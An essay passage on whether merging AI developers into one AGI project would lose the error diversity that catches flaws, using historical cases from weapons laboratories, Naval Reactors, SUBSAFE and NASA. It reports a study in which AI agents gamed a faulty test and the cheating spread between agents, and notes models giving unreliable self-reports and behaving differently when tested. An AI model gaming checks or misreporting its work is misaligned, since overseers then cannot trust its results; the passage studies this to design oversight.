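Research on computer code suggests the opposite trend. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems, and the stronger models tended to fail in more distinctive ways. The results may differ because a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, while a program can go wrong in many ways. None of these studies included the frontier models of late 2026, so it is unclear which trend applies to them.

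Nogueira and colleagues measured how much variety helped in their own task. A vote among five programs written by a mixture of models achieved 44 percent of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, compared with 24 percent when one model wrote all five. Even with several models, the vote therefore missed most of the possible improvement, and using a single model cut the gain by nearly half.

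### When agents copy one another

In these comparisons the models worked separately. Agents in a large project would read one another's work, so one agent's mistake could spread to the rest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this by giving about 20,000 AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade the agents to write code just to pass that test. An honest agent could either report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test.

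When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7 percent cheated, but 94 percent did so after seeing that a teammate had cheated and had the work accepted. Catching and rejecting the cheats was not enough to stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet about a third of the agents who could see the cheats in the team's records still cheated, because the rejected attempts showed them how to do it.

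Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent within three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the total down to 12 percent. On a second problem, every agent in these networks followed the rule. In another experiment, though, agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on a new task.

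Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. A project that used only the OpenAI model would have had no such agents to report the fault. But using only Claude would not be safe either. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so which model is more resistant may depend on the setting. All the agents in Vaid's large networks ran the same model, so the results don't show whether a few agents from a different developer would have contained the cheating.

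### How much variety is left to lose?

Supporters of a merger can reply that today's developers are already so similar that combining them would reduce variety less than their number suggests. Most frontier models use the same basic network design, the transformer, and train on overlapping text. Researchers read the same papers and move between companies, as Anthropic's founders did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also made similar mistakes, each accidentally letting graders see models' reasoning.

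The measurements give this reply some support, because they suggest that coming from different companies adds only a little variety to models' errors. In Kim and colleagues' data, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. Among the programs in Ron and colleagues' trial that failed at least once, 65 percent of pairs from the same coding system failed in exactly the same cases, compared with 55 percent of pairs from different systems.

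However, those figures describe companies that often train several distinct models, so they may understate how often models built from one pretrained base make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues mention two models from Meta, one of which apparently added vision to the other's underlying language model. When both were wrong, they gave the same answer 97 percent of the time. A merged project might therefore lose little variety if it kept developing its members' models separately, but it could lose most of it if it retrained everything from a single base.

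Models from different companies may not have independent origins either. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A government that measured independence by the number of companies would have treated the two models as independent sources.

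The reply is weaker for the other kinds of variety that a merger would reduce. Multiple-choice questions and programming problems test what models know and can do, not whether two companies would miss the same sign of deception or whether their leaders would dismiss the same warning. Companies that train similar models may still have different safety tests, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they examined each other's models in 2025. A competitor also still has a reason to look for faults even if its methods are nearly the same, and it may find some simply by making another attempt. A merged project would have to create that motive deliberately, for example by keeping rival teams.

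### Measuring the loss

Before any merger, developers could estimate how much their differences help them catch errors. Extending Anthropic's experiment with a planted flaw, researchers could plant 100 different flaws across a set of models and ask audit teams from several companies to find them. They would then compare the flaws found by pairs of teams from the same company with those found by pairs from different companies.

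Suppose every team finds 50 of the 100 flaws. Two teams with independent blind spots would find 75 between them, an improvement of 25. If pairs from the same company found 58 on average and pairs from different companies found 65, they would achieve 32 percent and 60 percent of that improvement, respectively. A pair from one company would then miss 7 more flaws than a pair from different companies. The researchers could repeat the exercise after the teams had spent six months using the same tools, to see whether working together made them more alike.

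Flaws that developers have already found by accident would provide a more realistic test. Each company could run the safety tests it had at the time on its competitors' flawed models. If a competitor's tests would have caught many flaws that the developer's own tests missed, a merger would put a lot of useful variety at risk. If both sets of tests missed nearly all the flaws, supporters of a merger would be right that keeping the companies separate provided little protection.

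Common faults may be a poor guide to rare ones. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, the programs' failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed, than on typical ones. A test that uses common faults could therefore overestimate how well separate developers protect one another in unusual situations. No practical experiment can measure that protection for the rarest failures, as Butler and Finelli argue about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If two safeguards each fail once in 10,000 cases, and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in 100 million cases. Confirming a rate that low with 95 percent confidence would take about 300 million trials without a joint failure.

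Planted flaws have another limitation, since researchers can plant only the kinds of flaw they have already imagined.

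## Can one programme keep competing teams inside it?

Supporters of consolidation can answer the monoculture objection by proposing rival teams inside the project. Each team would train its own models, design its own tests and look for mistakes in the others' work, while their common owner kept them from racing. Governments have run several weapons and space programmes in roughly this way, with mixed results.

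### What a second team costs

The economic case for competing teams comes from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force in the 1950s. Its economists thought the Air Force settled on designs too early, before anyone knew which would work. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommends running several projects at once in the early, cheaper stages of development. This helps most when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system.

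Nelson published a worked example in 1961, which Scherer (2011) re-examines in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. The Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, and flight tests then reveal whether the design is good or poor. A good design, which has a 40 percent chance, needs another $50 million and 20 months. A poor one needs $100 million and 50 months. If the Air Force builds *n* prototypes at once, the chance that all of them are poor is 0.6^*n*, so

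expected cost in millions = 10*n* + 50 + 50 × 0.6^*n*,

expected time in months = 40 + 30 × 0.6^*n*.

| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Total if each month costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months | $148 million |
| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months | $139 million |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months | $137 million |
| Four at once | $96 million | 44 months | $140 million |
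| Up to three, one after another | $80 million | 66 months | $146 million |

Two prototypes are cheaper and faster than one, because the second often saves the Air Force from finishing a poor design. Three are best if each month costs $1 million. Scherer added the option in the last row, in which the Air Force builds one prototype at a time and stops when it finds a good design. That strategy is the cheapest and the slowest, and it is best if a month costs less than about $500,000.

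Supporters of consolidation want a merged project because it would have more time, but a developer with plenty of time can save money by trying one approach after another rather than running competing teams in parallel. Scherer adds that working in sequence is more attractive when each result improves the next attempt, as it often does in research.

However, the Air Force needs only one fighter design, while a second alignment method is still useful after the first appears to work because it may reveal something the first missed. Scherer finds that parallel work is more worthwhile when further successes have value of their own.

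The political scientist Martin Landau made a similar argument about government in 1969, when reformers wanted to remove duplication between agencies. According to excerpts in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), he drew on the mathematician John von Neumann's proof that engineers can build a reliable system from unreliable parts if they include enough spares. Landau also thought duplication was necessary for noticing mistakes. In a passage reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he describes every plan as an experiment. Officials who follow only one plan have nothing to compare it with, so they cannot tell whether another would have done better.

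Acquisition Talk gives the example of rocket launches. The US Defense Department was paying an average of more than $400 million per launch, and SpaceX then showed that a launch to low Earth orbit could cost less than $100 million. But SpaceX was an independent company with its own investors, so this example is better evidence for outside competitors than for rival teams under one director.

### How the Manhattan Project used its backups

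In May 1942 the American atomic bomb effort had five possible ways to produce material for a bomb, and its leaders expected each to cost about $100 million. James Conant, one of the scientists in charge, warned that dropping any of them might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

The Manhattan Project had two candidate materials for a bomb. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium and is chemically almost identical to the rest, so engineers had to separate it by a tiny difference in mass. Plutonium is easier to separate chemically, but they first had to make it in a nuclear reactor, and scientists knew very little about it. The project cancelled one uranium method, the centrifuge, in November 1942. It then built plants for two others, electromagnetic separation and gaseous diffusion, as well as reactors for plutonium.

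*The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) describes how the project's leaders managed these routes. The Los Alamos laboratory also worked on more than one bomb design. Its first priority was a gun that would fire one piece of uranium or plutonium into another to start the chain reaction. As a backup, a small group studied implosion, in which surrounding explosives crush a plutonium core. An even smaller group worked on a hydrogen bomb.

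In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor. Its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples made in a particle accelerator. In a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of plutonium into another, the chain reaction would therefore start before the pieces had fully met, and the bomb would fizzle. By July further measurements had confirmed the result. The project had no bomb design that could use the plutonium it could now make, and it had far too little uranium-235, which should still work in a gun.

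Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, reorganised it around implosion within two weeks. For a month he kept the people and equipment he would need to restart work on the plutonium gun, in case the measurements were wrong. The small group's experiments gave the larger effort a starting point, though some scientists still doubted that implosion was possible. The laboratory settled on a design around the end of February 1945 and tested it successfully in July.

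Both uranium plants were also behind schedule. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested adding a third method, thermal diffusion, which the project had rejected at the start. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of an experimental plant. The new plant enriched uranium only slightly, but the other plants could enrich its output further. By spring 1945 the project had found that the three processes worked best in sequence.

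Lenfle concludes that managers of parallel teams can do more than pick a winner. They can also move staff between approaches, add new ones or combine several. The uranium processes were easy to combine because they all produced the same material. AI developers could similarly have two monitors read the same records, but two training methods that change the same weights might interfere with each other.

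The implosion group is probably the best historical example of a backup team rescuing a single project. It supplied a replacement for the gun design but did not help find the design's flaw. Physicists found the flaw by measuring a new sample, and the result was clear enough that the laboratory accepted it. A flaw in an alignment method may not show up in any measurement that developers know how to make.

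The history of thermal diffusion also counts against monopoly. The method was available in 1944 because the physicist Philip Abelson had kept developing it for the US Navy, independently of the Manhattan Project. An AGI project that banned outside research could not recover a rejected idea this way.

Groves paid for so many approaches because, in his words, "Time was more important than money". Lenfle thinks the leaders would probably have done more basic research first if they had not been in a hurry. This fits Nelson's example, and it means we should not expect a slower AGI project to copy the Manhattan Project's parallel teams unless its rules require them.

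The Air Force used the same strategy for its first long-range ballistic missiles. The Atlas missile had very thin steel tanks that needed internal pressure to keep their shape. It lit all its main engines on the ground, because engineers were unsure that a large engine would start at high altitude. In 1955 the Air Force ordered a second missile, Titan, from a different company. Titan had a sturdier frame and an upper stage that ignited in flight. Both missiles worked and entered service, so the Air Force never needed Titan to replace a failed Atlas, but it could not have known this in 1955.

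### Two laboratories with one owner

Los Alamos was the only American laboratory designing nuclear explosives until 1952. The physicist Edward Teller thought it was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb, and he and Ernest Lawrence campaigned for a second laboratory. The Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the weapons programme, opposed the idea at first but had changed its mind by spring 1952, according to a history by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The new laboratory opened at Livermore, California, that September.

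According to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), Livermore's task was to develop designs deliberately different from those of Los Alamos, partly to reduce the risk of shared blind spots. Its first few designs failed in tests in 1953 and 1954, but it began to succeed in 1955. The two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War, which led to smaller warheads and to explosives less likely to go off by accident.

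Los Alamos showed that an X-ray laser Livermore was developing, powered by a nuclear bomb, would not work. The government funded both laboratories, yet Los Alamos had the expertise and independence to refute Livermore's project. Supporters of a merged AGI project would want its teams to do the same for each other.

The rivalry also caused ill feeling. Los Alamos scientists resented the credit Livermore received for the hydrogen bomb, because their own laboratory had run the tests that led to it. Washington Monthly reports that historians nevertheless think the ill feeling was probably worthwhile, because competition produced the bomb sooner. But speed is not what an AGI project would want from its rival teams.

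The period after 1992 is more relevant to alignment. The United States stopped testing nuclear explosives that year, so neither laboratory could settle a dispute by setting off a bomb. They now compare predictions from separate computer programs that use different assumptions about how plutonium behaves. The laboratories have more confidence in a result when the programs give similar answers, and they look for the reason when the answers differ.

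Since 2008, each laboratory's director has also been able to ask a team from the other laboratory to assess specific questions about the weapons he is responsible for. The visiting team uses its own methods and reports directly to the director who requested the review. No funding depends on the outcome. According to the National Academies, current and former directors say the scheme has succeeded because it has no winner or loser.

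A competition to design a new warhead, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, went much worse. Each team had to criticise the other's design at a large meeting attended by military and energy officials. The criticism improved both designs, but it left resentment between the laboratories that had not faded by 2015. Congress cancelled the programme before anyone built a prototype. The committee recommended that rivals review each other's work, and have a chance to answer criticisms, before presenting to the officials who choose between them.

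The committee concluded that independent teams were worth their extra cost, but its evidence is less decisive than that. It found few cases of a review leading to a major change of course and no clear example of a review missing a problem, though a missed problem would be very hard to recognise without testing a weapon. The laboratories can also check their computer programs against records of more than 1,000 past American test explosions, while developers of the first superhuman AI would have no comparable records.

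Independent teams inside a programme may not be enough either. At Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, staff reviewed a safety system several times without noticing a mathematical error. A reviewer from Britain's nuclear weapons establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found the error. The National Academies warn that insiders can be too close to a technology to see its subtle weaknesses.

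### When rivalry does harm

The Soviet attempt to land on the Moon shows what can happen when rival teams depend on each other and nobody settles their disputes. Design bureaus led by Sergei Korolev and Vladimir Chelomei competed for money and political support. In 1964 the government gave Korolev the landing and Chelomei a separate flight around the Moon, which divided scarce resources between two spacecraft and two large rockets.

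Korolev also needed engines from Valentin Glushko, the country's leading engine designer, but the two disagreed about which fuel to use, and Glushko worked with Chelomei instead. Korolev turned to an aircraft-engine bureau with little experience of rockets. Its engines were fairly small, so the first stage of his N1 rocket needed 30 of them. Engineers never fired the complete stage on the ground before a launch. The N1 was launched four times between 1969 and 1972 and failed each time.

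Rivalry was only one reason the Soviet Union lost the race to the Moon. It also started later than the United States and spent less, and Korolev died in 1966. At NASA, by contrast, the centres argued for competing ways of reaching the Moon until 1962, when headquarters chose one and everyone worked on it. The Soviet bureaus had the drawbacks of competition without being independent of each other, because Glushko could damage Korolev's rocket by refusing to help.

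Rival teams can cause trouble even when they are on good terms. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) gives three reasons why adding guards at nuclear sites might not make them safer.

A backup can create a new way for everything to fail at once, as when an extra guard is working for the thieves. In an AGI project, every team that holds a copy of a dangerous model is another group from which someone could steal it. Suppose each team has a 10 percent chance of missing a serious flaw, independently of the others, and each copy adds a 1 percent chance of theft or escape. The chance of a disaster, from either a flaw that every team misses or a lost copy, is 10.9 percent with one team, 3.0 percent with two, 3.1 percent with three and 4.0 percent with four. Under these assumptions, adding a second team greatly reduces the risk, but adding a third slightly increases it.

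Sagan's other two reasons concern how people behave. They may put in less effort because they expect a colleague to catch what they miss, which he calls social shirking. They may also take more risks because they feel protected. The space shuttle Challenger had two rubber seals in each joint of its booster rockets, and managers had tolerated damage to the first seal on earlier flights partly because they trusted the second. On the cold morning of the 1986 launch, both seals in one joint failed. An AGI project might similarly release a model despite its own team's doubts because a second team had approved it.

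In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a security system with a growing number of guards. The results supported two of Sagan's three arguments, including the one about common failures. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) thinks the same problems arise wherever managers decide how many people to assign to a safety-critical task.

However, Yellman (2006) argues in *Redundancy in Designs* that an earlier article in the same journal overemphasised the pitfalls. He distinguishes between failures that spread from one component to another and failures that have a common outside cause. The distinction is useful for AI because the remedies differ. Separate computer networks could stop one team's rogue agents from reaching the other team's systems, but they would not help if both teams had trained their models on the same flawed data.

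### What a second team would need

A rival team needs its own budget, and in AI that mostly means its own chips. Korolev's dependence on Glushko shows the danger of relying on a competitor for something essential. But dividing a project's chips would slow both teams. If the largest training run a project can do grows fourfold each year, splitting its chips equally between two teams would set each back six months, at least half of the 6-to-12-month lead Amodei thinks American companies have over China. If the main team kept three quarters of the chips, it would lose only about two and a half months, but the second team would lose a year.

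That might be acceptable if the second team's main job were to examine the first team's models. The second team would still have a weaker but independently trained model to help with the checking. Giving it no training run of its own would be much cheaper, but then both teams would inherit any flaw in the shared pretrained model.

The teams also have to keep using different methods. The National Academies note that staff now move between Los Alamos and Livermore, and that officials encourage the laboratories to share computer programs, which has led some observers to worry about their independence. Sharing probably looks sensible each time, since it saves work and spreads good ideas. Teams in a merged AGI project would be tempted to share for the same reasons, so the project might need a rule that each team chooses its own tests and recruits some of its own staff.

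Competing teams also need access to each other's results, because a team cannot find mistakes in work it never sees. The two weapons laboratories shared the results of failed tests so that both could look for the cause. In an AGI programme, a team could record its own verdict on a model, then get the other team's full training records and investigate any disagreement.

It is harder to protect a competing team from the director. Lenfle considers powerful central management essential to parallel work, since someone has to understand every approach and move people between them. Oppenheimer could not have rescued the plutonium bomb without that authority. But a director with the same authority could close a team that kept finding problems. One compromise would let the director add teams and move staff, while an outside board controlled the second team's minimum budget and had to approve its closure.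 The team would report serious findings to both the board and the director.

### Why managers cut the second team

A second team's costs appear in every budget, but its benefits are occasional and easy to overlook. If the team had a 10 percent chance of catching a serious mistake each year, it would have a 73 percent chance of catching none in three years. A manager looking for savings would then see three years of spending on salaries and chips, and no serious mistakes caught. Even catching a mistake may look like obstruction if it delays a model that everyone else wants to release.

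The weapons programme has made such cuts. In 1996 and 1997, separate teams from Los Alamos and Livermore, each with colleagues from Sandia, independently examined every part of the W76 warhead. The National Academies report that officials then replaced this process with smaller, less formal reviews that seemed less cumbersome. The laboratories have not held a full competition to design a nuclear explosive since 1992, though the end of testing and the lack of demand for new warheads explain much of that.

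Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, saying the merger would speed up its progress. A national project that believed China was catching up would have a similar reason to combine its teams.

Project managers' training can also discourage parallel efforts. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020), Lenfle and a co-author recall telling experienced project managers how the bomb was built. The managers disliked what they heard because trial and error and parallel attempts broke the rules they had learned about controlling a project in orderly phases.

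In *The arrogance of optimism*, Landau and Chisholm (1988) blame the pursuit of efficiency more generally. They argue that an organisation with no spare people or parts cannot tolerate mistakes, and that managers who plan for success tend to suppress bad news. They cite a Chrysler factory line that ran without a stock of spare parts. A strike elsewhere soon idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike. They want independent experts to search for failures before they happen and to have the power to question the people in charge.

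Tight budgeting does not always eliminate duplication. Acquisition Talk blames the loss of duplication on the planning system that Robert McNamara introduced at the Defense Department in the 1960s, but a reader replied that the department kept bombers, land-based missiles and submarines under that system. Each could deliver nuclear weapons if the others failed, and officials thought the Soviet threat justified the expense. An AGI project's leaders might likewise protect a second team if they believed their first team could be dangerously wrong. Leaders with more confidence in their first team would be more likely to close the second.

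## Do Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE show that a single owner can be safe?

Supporters of a single AGI project can point to two US Navy programmes that have kept up expensive safety checks for decades and have very good records. Naval Reactors is responsible for the nuclear reactors that power the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers. SUBSAFE exists to keep submarines from flooding and to make sure they can surface if they flood.

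### One director for every naval reactor

Hyman Rickover, then a Navy captain, founded Naval Reactors in 1948 and ran it for more than 33 years. It belongs to both the Navy and the Department of Energy, under one director. When Rickover retired, President Reagan formalized this arrangement in Executive Order 12344 (Reagan Library, 1982). The director serves for eight years, has direct access to the secretaries of both departments, and controls the design, construction, testing, maintenance and disposal of the reactors. The director also sets safety standards, runs training and has a say in who operates the reactors.

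Congress has since made the arrangement harder to undo. Under the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), the order stays in force until another law changes it. The director's eight-year term is less secure, because the two secretaries can agree to end it early. Admiral John Richardson served only from 2012 to 2015.

Headquarters staff make all the major technical decisions. Officers spend 24 weeks in the classroom and another 24 learning to run a working reactor, and they must requalify on each ship they join. Rickover wanted operators to understand both how to follow a procedure and why it worked. Houston told senators in *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (2026) that as director he still interviews hundreds of officer candidates himself, as Rickover did.

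The Navy's nuclear ships have travelled more than 179 million miles, according to *Access anywhere, anytime* (Houston, 2026). The US military news service DVIDS gives totals of 273 reactors and more than 7,700 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) in *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief*. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The U.S. Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) reports that the programme has never had a reactor accident, or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment.

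Running for 7,700 reactor-years without an accident is strong evidence of safety, but it does not rule out a small risk. If accidents happened at random, on average once every 2,600 reactor-years, the Navy would have had about a 5 percent chance of seeing none so far. With the programme's current 96 reactors, that rate would mean an accident about every 27 years.

The programme also writes and enforces its own safety standards, as the U.S. Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification* explains. Federal and state agencies survey the environment around its bases, but they have less insight into its engineering decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Life of the Ship Reactors and Accelerated Testing* calls for a transparent review of one such decision, to build reactors that last a submarine's whole life without refuelling. Engineers learn a good deal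 by checking used reactor cores against their predictions. USS Virginia entered service in 2004 with a core designed to last 33 years, so they may have to wait until about 2037 to examine it.

### What the Navy changed after Thresher

USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on April 10, 1963, killing all 129 people on board. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew then could not surface, probably because ice blocked the system that should have blown water out of the ballast tanks. Naval Reactors does not count this as a reactor accident, although the loss of reactor power helped sink the submarine.

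The Navy had no commercial competitor, yet it let the schedule limit a safety check on Thresher. During the submarine's last overhaul, inspectors used a new ultrasonic method on 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints and found that 14 percent were substandard. At that rate, more than 400 joints would have been substandard. But the inspectors had to work without delaying the vessel, and it went back to sea.

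SUBSAFE began two months after USS Thresher sank. It covers only the parts that keep water out or help a flooding submarine return to the surface, while other programmes deal with reactors, weapons and fire. The Navy scrapped USS Miami after a shipyard worker set fire to it in 2012, but the loss does not count as a SUBSAFE failure. This narrow scope lets engineers define which parts are critical and apply strict rules to all of them.

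The Navy certifies a submarine only on what it calls objective quality evidence, which means records such as weld forms and pressure-test results, signed by the people who did the work. A respected welder's assurance that a joint is sound does not count, and the Navy will not certify even excellent work without the record. It keeps the records for the life of the submarine. Anyone who later repairs a part inside the SUBSAFE boundary must document the job and show that the part is back in its certified condition.

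Auditors check a sample of this evidence and some of the installed equipment before a new or overhauled submarine goes to sea. They also audit the shipyards, the contractors and the Navy's own headquarters to see whether their procedures are sound.

Three offices must agree before the Navy certifies a submarine. The programme manager looks after cost and schedule, the technical authority sets the engineering requirements and rules on exceptions, and the safety office runs the audits. Any of them can stop the process until the others resolve its concern, so SUBSAFE is a hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) describes this division as a separation of powers. A programme manager may prefer a cheaper design, but can choose only among designs the technical authority accepts.

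The separation is not complete. In 2003 the safety office sat in the same directorate as the submarine engineers who represented the technical authority, and the head of that directorate certified submarines after major overhauls.

The Navy created an independent safety office only in September 1985, after ordering a review of the whole SUBSAFE programme in 1984. Reviewers found that past success had made people complacent and that they were starting to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. SUBSAFE had been getting worse for some time even though no submarine had been lost, so counting sinkings would not have revealed the problem.

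#### How much did SUBSAFE help?

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or about one every three years. It has lost one since, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men on board. The Navy had not certified Scorpion. Five years after Thresher, it was still sending uncertified submarines to sea, with limits on how they could operate. Sullivan told Congress that the evidence suggested Scorpion sank from a cause SUBSAFE would not have addressed, though the cause remains uncertain. According to NAVSEA, the naval command that runs SUBSAFE, the Navy has never lost a certified submarine.

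| Period | Submarines lost outside combat | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1915–1945 | 13 | One every 2.4 years |
| 1946–1963 | 3 | One every 6 years |
| 1964–2026 | 1 | One in 63 years |

The usual before-and-after comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because losses had already become rarer before it began. Most of the 16 submarines sank when the technology was much cruder, and five sank between 1941 and 1944, when the Navy was expanding quickly. But even at the post-war rate of one loss every six years, the Navy would have lost about ten submarines since 1963. Better designs probably explain part of the improvement, but their effect is hard to separate from SUBSAFE's because SUBSAFE also changed the designs.

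### NASA was a single owner too

NASA was in sole charge of the space shuttle, and it lost Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Seven astronauts died each time. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's August 2003 report compared NASA with both Navy programmes.

A piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the damage, but foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. They decided this strike was harmless before anyone analysed it. The shuttle broke apart on its way back to Earth.

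The Board blamed this partly on how NASA had organised its checks. The shuttle programme decided how much safety work to buy from NASA's centres, so the people checking the programme depended on it for money. One official at the Johnson Space Center advised the programme on safety, ran the centre's shuttle safety division and led a safety review for headquarters, and so was responsible for independently assessing their own work. The programme manager's safety staff was one person. NASA had also cut mandatory inspection points by more than half.

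In the Navy programmes, the people who set technical requirements did not have to worry about meeting a schedule. The Board considered this separation crucial and concluded that an independent technical authority should control safety requirements and any exceptions to them. It also found that dissent reached the top more easily in Naval Reactors. Leaders there asked for minority opinions, and if nobody offered one, managers had to examine the decision critically themselves.

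Naval Reactors had learned more from NASA's mistakes than NASA had. Since 1996 it had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger accident, while NASA had not used any of its past accidents to train new engineers or future managers. A sole AGI project would have fewer outside accidents to learn from, because no other developer would be building comparable systems.

Before it lost Columbia, NASA already knew that the Navy did some things better. NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) listed SUBSAFE's strengths, which included allowing few exceptions and checking compliance separately. But NASA completed the report on December 20, 2002, six weeks before the accident, which left far too little time to reorganise the shuttle programme.

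The comparison between NASA and the Navy is somewhat unfair. Launching people into space is probably more dangerous than sending them to sea, and the Board knew which programmes had failed before it looked for the reasons. But NASA's experience still shows that a single owner does not guarantee good checks.

The Board's other example of good practice involved several developers. Private companies build the rockets that launch US Air Force satellites, and the nonprofit Aerospace Corporation, which faces no pressure over cost or schedule, independently verifies that each rocket is ready. The Board reported a failure rate of 2.9 percent for these launches, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. The rockets and missions may also have differed, so the checks might not explain the whole gap.

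Admiral Frank Bowman, who ran Naval Reactors in 2003, attributed much of the programme's success to clear, centralised authority, with all decisions running through the director (*2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science*). Such authority is a better argument for consolidation than single ownership alone, because a director who controls both design and training can use what operators learn to improve the next reactor.

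### The Soviet submarines

The Soviet state owned its nuclear submarines, the bureaus that designed them and the yards that built them. In July 1961 one of the reactors on K-19 lost its coolant in the North Atlantic. The submarine had no backup cooling system, so crew members built one in a highly radioactive compartment, and eight of them died within weeks. In May 1968 fuel failed in one of K-27's liquid-metal-cooled reactors, and nine men died.

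A single owner ran the Soviet submarine fleet from 1965 to 1985 but did not stop a refuelling error from recurring. In 1965 the reactor of K-11 started up out of control while workers were lifting its lid to refuel it. In August 1985 workers refuelling K-431 near Vladivostok made a similar mistake. They raised the reactor's lid too far and pulled up the control rods, which had been holding back the chain reaction. The reactor exploded and killed ten people.

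Supporters of consolidation can reply that the Soviet fleet had one owner but no equivalent of Rickover. Different ministries were responsible for the reactors and the ships, and the navy operated what they delivered. This is fair, and it supports Bowman's view that someone should be in charge of the reactors from design to disposal. But it means that merging AI companies would not be enough, because the merged project might divide responsibility as badly as the Soviet Union did.

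A difference in time pressure does not obviously explain the contrast either, since the two navies were racing each other. Rickover's team sent a nuclear submarine to sea less than seven years after founding the programme. It also developed two kinds of reactor at once, one using pressurised water and the other liquid metal, and tried both at sea. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the liquid-metal reactor in USS Seawolf worked, but experience showed that pressurised water was the better choice. The U.S. Navy has used pressurised-water reactors in every nuclear warship it has designed since.

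### When the evidence is false

SUBSAFE's records protect a submarine only if they are true. A foundry in Tacoma, Washington, later owned by Bradken, cast steel for submarine hulls. From 1985 to 2017, its head metallurgist falsified the results of strength and toughness tests for more than 240 batches of steel, changing failures to passes. Some of the tests had to be done at −100°F, which she told investigators she thought was stupid.

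A colleague in the foundry's laboratory noticed altered records in 2017. Bradken told the Navy about the discrepancies but at first suggested they were not fraud. Bradken paid a $10.9 million settlement in 2020, and a court sentenced the metallurgist to two and a half years in prison in 2022. Nobody has reported a hull failing because of the steel, though the Navy had to do extra work to ensure its submarines were safe.

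Paperwork audits had little chance of catching this, because the records looked complete. The Navy needed someone else to test the steel. If, say, one casting in ten was below standard, an independent laboratory retesting 30 castings at random would have had a 96 percent chance of finding at least one bad one.

In September 2024, the owner of the Newport News shipyard in Virginia disclosed that some of its workers had knowingly departed from welding procedures on submarines and aircraft carriers. The Navy secretary told Congress that the problem affected 26 vessels, three of them already in service. The Navy judged those three safe to operate. The company learned of the welds because staff were willing to report them internally after the normal controls had missed the problem.

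AI developers could face a worse version of this problem, because the system under test may help produce the evidence. If a developer certified models based on the models' own reports, which have already proved unreliable at OpenAI, it would be relying on evidence like the Bradken metallurgist's test results. The developer would need records that the model could not alter and a separate team to repeat some of the tests.

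### What would carry over to AGI?

Naval Reactors works with a technology that changes slowly and that physicists understand well. Its reactors are small, fairly simple and stable enough to handle disturbances without immediate action by the crew. The Navy runs prototypes on land before it sends a new design to sea, and Houston told senators that the reactor plant for the new Columbia-class submarines took more than two decades to develop. By contrast, AI companies replace their frontier models within months, and nobody can predict everything a model will do by reading its weights. Unlike steel, a model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

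SUBSAFE can require objective evidence because engineers know how strong a pipe joint has to be. Nobody knows what test results would prove that a model is aligned. An AGI project could more easily require such evidence for containment, which resembles SUBSAFE's purpose of keeping water out and getting the submarine back to the surface. The project could require recorded proof that a test environment has no internet connection, that the weights are secure and that staff can shut the model down. Any change to the model's permissions would require new evidence.

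Such a rule might have prevented some of the break-ins of 2026. If the testing contractor, Irregular, had been required to try to get online from each test environment and sign a record of the result, it would probably have found the connections it had left open by mistake.

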